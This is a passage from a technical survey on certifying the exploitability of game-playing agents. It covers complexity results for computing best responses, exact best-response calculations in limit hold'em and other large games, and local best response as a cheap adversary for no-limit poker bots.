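A tester who can't work through all the beliefs can still get an upper bound on the adversary's success by assuming that she sees more than she does. An intruder who knows the assignment always picks the unwatched door and wins with probability 1.0, so 1.0 is an upper bound for the intruder who doesn't know it. In a closely related result, Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) prove in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* that restoring what a player has forgotten leaves all her deterministic plans available and may add new ones.

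In this example the bound is useless, since 1.0 would be an upper bound for any guard at all. But the tester can reveal the assignment later. Suppose the intruder learns it only after surviving a certain number of looks, and plays optimally with that prospect in mind:

| The intruder learns the assignment | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1.000 |
| After 1 look | 0.900 |
| After 2 looks | 0.810 |
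| After 3 looks | 0.752 |
| After 4 looks | 0.728 |
| After 5 looks | 0.720 |

Each row requires only a finite calculation, because play is simple after the secret is revealed. By the fifth look, the reveal comes too late to be worth waiting for, so the bound equals the true value. The bound won't always tighten this quickly, and each extra step before the reveal multiplies the number of histories to consider. But every row gives a valid bound, so a tester can stop at any of them.

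The extra information may also change the game value, so a bound on exploitability must subtract the value of the original game. Suppose the rules allow the guard to move. A guard who tosses a new coin before each of the intruder's moves concedes only 0.5, since a look then doesn't reveal where the guard will be next. The intruder can also secure 0.5 against any guard by choosing a door at random. The game value is therefore 0.5, and the original guard's exploitability is $0.72-0.5=0.22$. But if the intruder sees the guard's position before she tries a door, every guard loses every time. The game value rises to 1.0, and subtracting it would make the original guard's exploitability appear to be zero. Subtracting the original value of 0.5 from the relaxed upper bound of 1.0 shows that the exploitability is at most 0.5.

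### How hard the exact answer is

How hard it is to compute an exact best response depends on how the game is written down, how long it lasts and what the adversary remembers.

| Adversary | Description of the problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | Full game tree | Polynomial in the size of the tree |
| Remembers everything | POMDP, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
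| Remembers everything | POMDP, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable |
| Has a fixed amount of memory | POMDP, unlimited number of steps | NP-hard |
| Forgets, or is a team that can't communicate | Full game tree | NP-hard |

A game tree lists every possible sequence of moves and chance events. If the tree is finite and the adversary has perfect recall, one pass from the ends of the tree back to its root finds a best response. In the guard example with at most one look, the information set "the signal names door 1" contains two situations. The guard is at door 1 in the first, which is reached with probability $0.5\times0.9\times0.8=0.36$, and at door 2 in the second, which is reached with probability $0.5\times0.9\times0.2=0.09$. Trying door 2 wins only in the first situation, so it contributes 0.36 to the adversary's chance of winning, while trying door 1 contributes 0.09. The other signal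 also contributes 0.36, for a total of 0.72. Dividing 0.36 by the sum of the two probabilities would give the belief of 0.8, but the adversary can compare the doors without it.

In a longer tree, the algorithm settles the last decisions first. This works because the adversary has perfect recall, so all the situations in one information set follow the same earlier moves by her. The probability with which she made those moves scales the value of every option equally and can't change which is best. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) credits the polynomial-time result for perfect recall to Koller and Megiddo (1992). Working through the whole tree this way is possible in poker, but it takes a long time.

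A POMDP is often a far more compact description than a tree. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied POMDPs given as lists of states, actions, observations and probabilities, with no more steps than states. They proved that deciding whether some policy achieves a given average payoff is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of them. This doesn't contradict the one-pass method, because that method's running time is measured against the size of the tree, not the size of the POMDP's description. With 50 states, three actions, two observations and 50 steps, the POMDP fits on a few pages, but the tree may have $6^{50}$ histories, or about $8\times10^{38}$.

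Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP without a limit on the number of steps and every threshold, whether some policy does better than the threshold. This holds whether policies are measured by their probability of ever reaching a goal, their total payoff (with or without discounting) or their average payoff.

With discounting, the theorem rules out only the exact comparison. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so a calculation over 66 steps gives the best-response value to within 0.01. This calculation always ends, though it may be very large.

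No general cut-off of this kind exists for the probability of ever reaching a goal. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) notes that finding even a nearly optimal policy is undecidable for this objective, including when the player receives the same signal at every step and so learns nothing during play.

For this objective, only upper bounds on the intruder's success rate are hard to prove. If some intruder can get in more than 60% of the time, a program that tests longer and longer plans will eventually find a plan that does. Otherwise, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can confirm every true upper bound.

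Bose and colleagues show that the question can be answered in polynomial space if the adversary's memory is limited. Approximating the best achievable value is still NP-hard, even for a lone player who acts only on her latest signal, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known and most researchers expect that none exists. This holds even when chance only picks the starting point, the outcome of every later move is certain, and the player never returns to an earlier state. A certificate obtained this way covers only adversaries with the stated amount of memory. This limit doesn't weaken the certificate in the guard example, because the best intruder looks if she has no signal and otherwise acts on it.

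These theorems all concern the hardest cases in a family, so a particular game may be much easier. The guard with a hidden assignment is a POMDP with no limit on the number of steps, but we solved it by hand. The guard never moves, and after $n$ looks there are $2^n$ signal histories but only $n+1$ possible beliefs.

### Adversaries that forget and teams that can't talk

The one-pass method fails when the adversary forgets. Suppose an intruder must go straight at the first of two identical junctions and turn at the second, but can't tell them apart or remember whether she has already passed one. If she always goes straight or always turns, she never arrives. If she goes straight with probability $p$ at each junction, she succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, whereas with perfect recall she would always succeed.

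Unlike the adversaries considered so far, this one needs randomness. Her success rate is also a polynomial in $p$, because the same probability counts twice on one path. Tewolde and colleagues prove that such games can represent polynomials in general, which are hard to maximise. Deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a target payoff is NP-hard, even if the tree is three moves deep and she has only one information set. Approximation doesn't help much. Unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal, no algorithm can get within $\epsilon$ of the best value (relative to the range of possible values) in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\epsilon$.

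Tewolde and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard when the player never visits the same information set twice, even in trees of depth three with three actions at each information set. Čermák and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty in this setting. A player can choose the best action at every information set, given her other choices, and end up with a plan worth 2, although a better plan is worth almost 2.5. To find the better plan, she would have to change two choices at once. A program that improved the choice at one information set at a time could stop at 2, and a tester might report that as the worst case.

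How hard it is to find a best response depends on what the player forgets. Čermák and colleagues study games with A-loss recall, in which any loss of information can be traced to the player forgetting her own past action. Best responses in these games can be found in polynomial time. A player with a deterministic plan loses nothing by forgetting her own moves, since she can look them up in the plan, but the plan can't tell her a coin toss or card she has forgotten.

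A team with private information is mathematically the same as a single forgetful adversary, so forgetful adversaries are less contrived than they may sound. Suppose two intruders receive independent signals about the guard's position, each right with probability 0.8, and must each choose a door without speaking. They succeed only if both choose the unwatched door. Their best plan is for each to follow their own signal, which succeeds with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The equivalent single player would see the first signal, choose a door, forget both the signal and her choice, and then see the second signal and choose again.

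Treating this team as one well-informed adversary again gives an upper bound. If the intruders could pool their signals, they would be right whenever both signals are right (probability 0.64) and half the time when the signals disagree (adding 0.16), for a total of 0.80. So a tester who ignored the ban on communication would certify 0.80 when the true worst case is 0.64.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence between teams and forgetful players. Its examples include bridge, colluding poker players and security games with several attackers. Finding an equilibrium of such games is NP-hard, a result that goes back to Koller and Megiddo. The single-player results show that the problem remains hard even when one side's policy is fixed.

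Carminati and colleagues also show what makes the computation hard. They define a number $k$, the information complexity, which roughly measures how much a player can forget or how much teammates' information can differ. If the tree has $|\mathcal H|$ nodes and at most $b$ actions at each decision, their representation of a player's policies has a size of order $|\mathcal H|(b+1)^{k+1}$. With two actions per decision, the factor $(b+1)^{k+1}$ is 9 when $k=1$ and about 177,000 when $k=10$. The method assumes that players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out the junction example. In their experiments it was much faster than earlier methods when $k$ was low. Splitting an adversary into several players therefore doesn't by itself make the exact answer infeasible to compute, since the difficulty depends on how much each player knows that the others don't.

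### An agent drawn from a mixture

Hidden information can also come from the agent. The guard with a hidden assignment is a mixture of two policies, "always watch door 1" and "always watch door 2", with one drawn at random before the intruder arrives. A developer might similarly build a game-playing agent by training ten networks and drawing one before each match.

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) analyses such mixtures when each policy looks back at most $K$ rounds. Against a single policy, the adversary has an ordinary MDP and needs only $K$ rounds of memory. Against a mixture, she has a POMDP whose state consists of the last $K$ rounds, the state of the game and the policy that was drawn. She sees everything except the policy. Her best response may depend on the entire match, because any round might contain evidence about which policy she faces.

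Averaging the policies in each situation avoids the POMDP but evaluates a different agent. For the guard, it replaces the single coin toss with a new toss before every move, and we have seen that the resulting guard concedes 0.5 rather than 0.72. A tester who recorded only how often the guard watched each door would make this mistake.

Zhu and Lin prove that the mixture and its average are equally good opponents in repeated games with a single state, if the policies in the mixture have no memory. But the proof assumes that the responding player uses the same probabilities in every round, so it doesn't cover an adversary who learns during the match. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent tosses a coin once to choose rock or paper, then throws that for all 1,000 rounds. Against the average policy, which tosses a coin every round, always throwing paper is the best response and earns 500 points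 on average. Against the actual agent, an adversary can throw paper once, see what the agent throws, and win all the remaining rounds, for an average of 999.5 points.

Zhu and Lin say it is an open question whether mixtures are as hard as POMDPs in general. They show that computing a best response to a mixture is as hard as solving a contextual MDP, in which the player faces one of several MDPs, picked at random at the start, without being told which. They expect contextual MDPs to be about as hard as POMDPs in general, but the undecidability theorem doesn't establish this. Mixtures do have helpful structure, because the adversary needs a belief only about which policy was drawn. With ten policies, she has ten probabilities to track, even in a game with 1,000 visible states. Zhu and Lin also report that planning programs designed for partly visible states are significantly faster in practice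 than general POMDP methods.

### When the adversary doesn't know the policy

So far the adversary has known the agent's policy. The parity-with-noise result of Bai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies when she doesn't know it, even if she sees the entire state of the game. Their construction shows why the problem is hard.

In the parity problem, someone chooses a secret subset of $n$ positions. The learner receives random strings of $n$ bits, each labeled according to whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. A fixed fraction of the labels, less than half, is wrong. The task is to learn to predict the correct labels.

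Bai and colleagues turn this into a game. At each of the first $n$ steps, the agent plays a random bit and the adversary decides whether to count it. The state records the parity of the bits she has counted. (The transition table in their appendix swaps two entries, but the intended rule is clear from the proof.) At the last step the agent plays the noisy label, and the adversary wins if it matches the recorded parity. Her best response is to count exactly the secret positions. If 10% of the labels are wrong, she wins 90% of the time.

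If she counts any other fixed set of positions, she wins exactly half the time, because two different subsets give the same parity for exactly half of all strings. A set that is wrong in one position does no better than a random one, so she can't improve her policy gradually. With 100 positions there are about $10^{30}$ subsets. Bai and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that any polynomial-time method for learning a nearly best response to every fixed opponent in this game would also solve the parity problem. The hardness therefore depends on the conjecture that the parity problem has no polynomial-time solution. Testers who could only play against this agent would probably report that an adversary can win at most about 50% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

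The problem disappears if the testers can read the agent's code. To produce its last move, the agent only needs to remember whether it has played an odd or even number of ones in the secret positions. An adversary who knows these positions can track this too, since she sees every bit. Her MDP then has four states per step, from the two parities, or about 400 states for 100 positions. Value iteration would solve it almost instantly and certify that no adversary wins more than 90% of the time.

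One can also derive the bound while training the agent. The learning algorithms Bai and colleagues propose in the same paper keep an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each state's value. From the training record, the algorithms extract a policy that depends on the history of play. With high probability, a best response gains little more against this policy than against an optimal one. The guarantee comes from the gap between the two estimates, so it does not require finding the best response.

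## Exact best responses in games with billions of states

One pass through the game tree finds a best response if the adversary has perfect recall and knows the agent's policy. But in many games, the tree is so large that visiting each state just once would take years.

### Short rules, enormous games

The rules of a game usually name some variables, such as where each piece stands, and describe how moves change them, instead of listing every state. Each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of states. A building with 20 doors, each locked or unlocked, has about a million states, and one with 60 doors has about $1.15\times10^{18}$. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion. Finding the intruder who does best against a given guard takes time polynomial in the number of states, which can mean time exponential in the number of doors.

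Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that no method avoids this in general. The paper shows that, for planning problems given in a compact form of this kind, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of their description, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is as hard as any of them. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, while researchers believe but have not proven the same of the NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems in the last section.

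Limiting the game to polynomially many steps helps only a little, because Littman's problem is then PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* states both results for planners who see the whole state, so the difficulty doesn't come from hidden information.

These results carry over to certification because a fixed agent may have no influence on the game. The adversary then faces an ordinary planning problem, as an intruder does when the guard is asleep, and any planning problem can arise this way. But not every game is as hard as the worst case, and poker has several regularities that a program can use.

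### Four shortcuts through limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and every bet has a fixed size. The game has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all. Until their work in 2011, nobody had measured how much any serious program for this game could lose to a worst-case opponent. Their method reduced the time for this calculation to about a day.

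Most of the saving comes from searching a smaller tree. For each hand the adversary might hold, the ordinary method works out how likely the agent is to reach a given point in the betting with each of its own hands. But the agent can't see the adversary's cards, so its betting probabilities are the same whatever she holds. Johanson and colleagues therefore use the public tree, which contains only what both players can see. On the way down, the program passes along a list of how likely the agent is to get this far with each of its hands. On the way back up, it returns a list of values, one for each hand the adversary might hold. Where she moves, it picks the best action separately for each of her hands. Where the agent or chance moves, it adds up the lists from the branches.

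Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible hands, and the program can now look up the agent's policy once for all of them instead of once for each. Lookups can be slow because a policy may fill many gigabytes on a disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the reduction in lookups alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

At the end of a hand, the payoff depends only on whose hand ranks higher. The program can therefore sort the possible hands from weakest to strongest and, for each of the adversary's hands, use the total probability of the agent's hands below it and above it. These totals change only slightly from one hand to the next, so the program can update them as it moves through the list. Comparing every pair of hands directly would take more than a million comparisons, because with five shared cards on the table, either player may hold any of 1,081 hands.

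The two players can't hold the same card, so if the adversary has the ace and king of spades, the program subtracts every agent hand containing that ace and every one containing that king. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is the same as with the million comparisons, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

Before any shared cards appear, a two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades. Treating deals that differ only by swapping suits as one also makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent plays those deals identically, which a neural network generally won't do unless its designers build in the symmetry.

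Finally, the calculation splits into independent parts, because once the first three shared cards (the flop) are dealt, nothing that happens after a different flop matters. Seven betting sequences lead to a flop, and 1,755 different flops remain after merging equivalent suits, so there are 12,285 separate problems for each seat. Each takes about 4.5 minutes. A single processor would need 76 days for both seats, while 72 processors would finish in just over a day.

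None of these shortcuts involves an approximation, so the result is the exact best-response value apart from rounding errors. Checking it takes a comparable amount of work and is best done with a separately written program. Johanson and colleagues could make such checks for two very simple agents. An agent that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h. For an agent that always raises, they found a loss of 3,698 mBB/h, which matched a figure posted on a poker forum in 2007.

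### What the competition programs could lose

Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with permission from the programs' developers. The table compares each program's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mBB/h) | Exploitability (mBB/h) |
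|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first, although a best response beats it for 300 mBB/h, 40% of what a player loses by folding every hand. Both versions of Hyperborean are less than half as exploitable, but neither beat Rockhopper. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mBB/h, despite being almost three times as exploitable as the better Hyperborean. A developer who wanted to win this competition would have had little reason to minimise exploitability.

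A strong human professional aims to win at least 50 mBB/h, so even the least exploitable program could lose at more than 2.5 times that rate. Johanson and colleagues think an adversary is unlikely to achieve this without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. They are probably right, unless the adversary has a stolen copy of the program.

Most of these programs played the real game with a nearly optimal policy for a smaller one, which their developers made by grouping similar hands together. Exact best responses made it possible to measure how well this worked. Earlier experiments with toy poker had shown that a finer grouping can produce a much more exploitable policy. This doesn't seem to be common in limit hold'em, since exploitability fell as the groupings got finer for all four techniques that Johanson and colleagues tested.

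As the solver ran for longer, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, as expected from the theory, but exploitability in the real game dropped quickly and then slowly rose again. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on other data. A near-perfect score in the simplified game therefore doesn't certify that a strategy is hard to exploit in the real one.

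They also found that telling the solver that winners receive a 7% bonus produced a policy that was slightly less exploitable in the real game, which has no such bonus (261 mBB/h instead of 267). They couldn't fully explain this. Perhaps the distortion hides some of the errors that come from grouping hands. A difference of 6 mBB/h would be easy to miss in match results with margins of error like those in the table.

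### A solved game

In 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that a best response to their program Cepheus wins 0.986 mBB/h, less than a hundredth of what a best response to the best program in the table would win.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) credits this success to CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). In CFR, a program plays against itself and keeps a running total for every action at every information set. The total, called regret, measures how much better the program would have done by always taking that action there. The program then favours actions with high regret, and its average policy over all rounds approaches an optimal one. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, which usually speeds up convergence. The theory guarantees that the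 policy will eventually get close to optimal, but establishing how close Cepheus had come took a best-response calculation.

Bowling and colleagues illustrated the figure with a lifetime of poker. Suppose a perfect adversary plays Cepheus at 200 hands per hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over about 61 million hands, she wins about 60,000 big blinds on average. The standard deviation due to luck is around 5 big blinds for a single hand and about 39,000 over her career, so she has roughly a 6% chance of losing overall. Because this is above the 5% threshold they had set, Bowling and colleagues called the game essentially solved.

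The calculation also gives the game value to high precision. In the notation of the first section, $v$ lies between $-B_2$ and $B_1$, an interval of width $B_1+B_2$, which is twice the exploitability. The value of either seat is therefore known to within 2 mBB/h, although nobody has found an exactly optimal policy.

This is a full certificate because it covers every adversary who follows the rules of heads-up limit hold'em. It doesn't extend to the no-limit game, where players choose their bet sizes and there are about $10^{160}$ decision points.

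### Exact exploitability in about a minute

Researchers who train neural networks to play games with hidden information have mostly reported exact exploitability for very small games. The usual choice is Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill, because an agent meets the same few situations again and again. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote software that computes exact best responses in five larger games:

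| Game | States | Information sets | Game value for the first player | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 s |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 s |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 s |

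In this version of Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four dice. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is ordinary tic-tac-toe with the opponent's marks hidden. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn, while in the classical versions she tries another cell.

The times in the table come from a machine with 24 processor cores. Across machines and games, Rudolph and colleagues report roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The general-purpose routine in OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice that both programs could handle, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and the new software took 0.45 seconds.

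The software relies on a compact way of writing down policies called the sequence form. For each sequence of a player's own moves and observations, it records the product of the probabilities with which she chooses those moves. If $x$ is the adversary's list of such products and $y$ is the agent's, then her average gain is

$$u = x^{\top}A\,y,$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events. Once the agent is fixed, $y$ is constant. The program computes $g=Ay$, which has one number for each of the adversary's sequences, and the remaining problem is to maximise $x^{\top}g$. One backward pass over her information sets solves it.

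This representation is about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree. The matrix $A$ is still too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. In the board games, it divides the work among processors according to the 81 possible combinations of the first two moves. In Liar's Dice, where all moves after the roll are public, it uses a method similar to the public tree in poker.

Fast evaluation let Rudolph and colleagues compare seven training methods in 7,000 runs. They first tried 50 settings of each method in each game, with three runs per setting. They then ran the five best settings ten more times each, so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the outcome.

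Three policy gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, generally achieved the lowest exploitability and were about equally good. They gradually make successful actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy changes at once and discouraging overly predictable play. R-NaD, a related method designed for games with hidden information, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. NFSP, which trains against an average of its own earlier policies, also usually did worse. PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses, did poorly overall, though some of its runs found an optimal policy in classical Dark Hex. ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, was uncompetitive in every game.

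This was surprising because most earlier papers had included PPO only as a weak baseline. Many of them had compared methods through matches, in which method A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The ranking isn't final, because four of the five games are quite similar, Rudolph and colleagues tested only one variant of each older approach, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, although longer training would probably have helped all the methods.

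Rudolph and colleagues also give a short proof that one deterministic policy wins classical Dark Hex for the first player. They calculated the policy's exact result against an opponent who chooses among all legal moves at random, and it won with probability 1. A random opponent follows every line of play with positive probability, so a single losing line would have pulled the result below 1. The policy must therefore beat every opponent. The proof works only because the calculation was exact. Results against one weak opponent normally certify nothing, and even a million sampled games might all have missed a rare loss.

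Other researchers have started to use these games. Fan and Farina tested a modified version of PPO on three of them. Ordinary PPO judges an action partly by what happened afterwards, which depends on later actions that the players drew at random. The modified version averages over those later actions, which makes the judgement less noisy. Its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of the tuned baselines, which included PPO, PPG and MMD. (Fan and Farina give Liar's Dice 1.31 billion states, more than five times the figure in the table.)

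*NashDreamer*, whose agent trains partly on games generated by a learned model, uses the software for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where the agent reached the same exploitability as plain R-NaD with only about a quarter as much real play. For Battleship on a 5-by-5 board and Goofspiel (a bidding game) with 13 cards, the exact calculation was infeasible, so the paper uses learned adversaries, which give only a lower bound on exploitability. Fan and Farina likewise reported match results for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, which has at least $10^{53}$ information sets. Even limit hold'em has about 30 million times as many states as the largest game in the table, and exact results for it depended on regularities that other games may lack.

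### Reading a policy out of a program

All these calculations start from a table of the agent's probabilities, which testers fill by querying the agent at every information set. How long this takes depends mostly on how long the agent thinks about each move. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) reports times per move for several kinds of player. The last column applies them to the 27.3 million information sets of Abrupt Dark Hex, assuming one query at a time:

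| Agent | Time per move | Time to fill the table |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.0003 s | 2.3 hours |
| Tree search with 60 simulated games | 1 to 2 s | 10 to 21 months |
| Large language model | 9 to 27 s | 8 to 23 years |

These are only rough estimates because the times come from different games, and testers could shorten the wait by running many queries in parallel. Still, the network needs only an afternoon, and the best-response calculation itself takes a minute. For an agent that searches before each move, filling the table would be by far the slowest step.

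Randomness makes the problem worse. A network outputs a probability for each action, but a search often returns a single move, which may change if the search runs again. Suppose a search program for rock-paper-scissors picks each throw a third of the time. A tester who ran it once and saw "rock" would record an agent that always throws rock, with an exploitability of 1, when the true figure is 0. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 searches at a single information set.

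Exact results for searching agents therefore tend to come from small games. *Student of Games* (2021) evaluates a common form of tree search by running a separate search from every information set, and finds that even the best of many settings is exploitable for 465 mBB/h. Schmid reports results for a more careful method, continual re-solving, in Leduc poker and a small chase game. Continual re-solving computes a policy for every hand the program could be holding, not just its actual hand. One search per public situation should therefore fill in the table for all those hands at once, which in hold'em would be up to 1,326 entries.

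Evaluating the network alone requires assuming that adding search never hurts. Search does help in some experiments. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) compares networks with and without search in Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. Its plots show lower exploitability over the course of training when the search looks two or three actions ahead than when it looks one action ahead or the network plays without search.

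But search can also introduce new weaknesses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write search programs and measured their exploitability exactly in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. One component guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from her earlier moves. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. A worst-case adversary can choose her moves to make the guess wrong. Li and colleagues did not select the programs for low exploitability, so their development process would not have caught this.

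The amount of search also matters. Li and colleagues measured exploitability for fixed numbers of simulated games, but ran many of their other tests with a limit of 50 milliseconds per decision. Under a time limit, a faster computer runs more simulations, so a table recorded on one machine may describe a different policy from the one that runs on another.

Some researchers test a faster imitation of a searching agent instead of the agent itself. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an adversary trained against a network that had learned to copy an agent called SearchBot. The paper states that SearchBot itself is "almost certainly" less exploitable than the copy. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about how the two agents differ, and even an exact best response to the copy would certify only the copy's exploitability.

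## Local best response: a cheap adversary for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the exact calculation that worked for limit hold'em. A player may bet any number of chips up to her whole stack, so one decision can have nearly 20,000 options.

For years, developers of no-limit programs could therefore judge them only by match results. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed local best response, an adversary that looks one move ahead and guesses how the rest of the hand will go. Like an exact best-response calculation, it needs access to the agent's policy, but only in situations that come up while it plays.

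### How it chooses a move

The adversary keeps a list of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, with the probability that the agent holds each one. At the start, all hands that contain none of the adversary's own cards are equally likely. Whenever the agent acts, the adversary updates these probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, using the chance that the agent would take that action with each hand.

To choose a move, the adversary uses an approximation: it assumes that the agent may fold immediately afterward, but that otherwise both players check or call until the end of the hand. If the agent doesn't fold, the value of the move then depends only on how often the adversary's hand wins, which the adversary calculates by going through all the possible remaining shared cards.

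Let $M$ be the money in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, and $w$ the probability of winning against the agent's possible hands. For a bet that adds $x$ on top of the call, let $f$ be the probability that the agent folds and $w'$ the probability of winning if it doesn't. Folding counts as zero, and the other options are worth

$$\text{call: } wM-(1-w)c,\qquad \text{bet: } fM+(1-f)\big[w'(M+x)-(1-w')(c+x)\big].$$

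The adversary takes the option with the highest value. $w'$ differs from $w$ because an agent that stays in after a bet probably has a better hand.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, all the shared cards are out, and the adversary has no bet to call. The agent holds a strong hand with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25, and the adversary beats only the weak ones. Checking is worth $0.25\times10=2.5$. If the agent would fold all its weak hands and 60% of its strong ones to a bet of 10, it folds 70% of the time, and bluffing is worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times10=4$, so the adversary bluffs. If the agent still folded all its weak hands but only 20% of its strong ones, the same bluff would lose 2 on average, and the adversary would check.

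The adversary's moves are all legal and use only information that a player may have, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, even if the reasoning behind the moves is crude. The game value cancels because the adversary and the agent play both seats equally often. The measured winnings can exceed the agent's true exploitability only through luck in a finite number of hands.

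The method takes far less computation than searching the game, but more than playing it. For each bet size, the adversary has to compute what the agent would do with every hand the agent might hold. With $n$ bet sizes, this can take $1{,}326n+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary match, or about $n+1$ times if the agent computes its policy for all hands at once. In Lisý and Bowling's tests, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour without bets and generally up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes.

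### Four programs that did worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling tested the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Like most of the limit programs, all four grouped similar hands together, and their simplified games also allowed only a few bet sizes.

Each result is an average over 2 × 50,000 duplicate hands. In duplicate poker, the two sides replay the same deals with their seats switched, so each gets the good cards once (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *OpenHoldem*). The table gives the adversary's winnings in mBB/h for several sets of allowed moves. Where the adversary may choose its moves only in the last two of the four betting rounds, it checks or calls in the first two.

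| Adversary's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or all in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Act1 did best, and its worst result was a loss of 3,302 ± 122 mBB/h. With 97.5% confidence, every program can therefore lose more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. The matches between the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mBB/h, which gave no sign that losses more than a hundred times as large were possible.

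Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to this adversary. That doesn't prove Slumbot is more exploitable, because both losses are only lower bounds on exploitability and a better adversary might reverse the order.

Lisý and Bowling traced much of the Hyperborean programs' losses to how the programs grouped hands. The adversary still won more than 4,700 mBB/h from each program when it could use only the bet sizes in that program's own simplified game, so unfamiliar bet sizes didn't cause those losses.

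### Why more options can lower the estimate

Local best response can win less when it has more betting options, unlike a true best response, which can ignore the useless ones. Hyperborean 2013 lost 5,062 mBB/h to a local best response that waited two rounds before betting, but only 619 mBB/h to one that could use the same bets from the start.

Lisý and Bowling explain this with an agent that always calls. A best response to it waits until all the cards are out, then goes all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. This happens in half the hands. It wins three quarters of those and loses the rest, so its average profit over all hands is a quarter of a 200-big-blind stack, or 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, but 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

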